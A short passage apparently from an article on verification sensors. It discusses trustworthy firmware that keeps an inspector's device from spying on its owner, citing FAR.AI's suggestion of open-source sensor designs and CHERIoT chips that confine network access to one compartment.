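An outside sensor would also need trustworthy firmware, partly because the owner would worry that the inspector was using it to spy. FAR.AI's summary suggests open-source sensor designs to show that a device can't send out more than both sides agreed. A CHERIoT chip would suit this job well because its linker report could show the owner that only one small compartment has access to the network, and the processor would enforce that restriction on the rest of the firmware.
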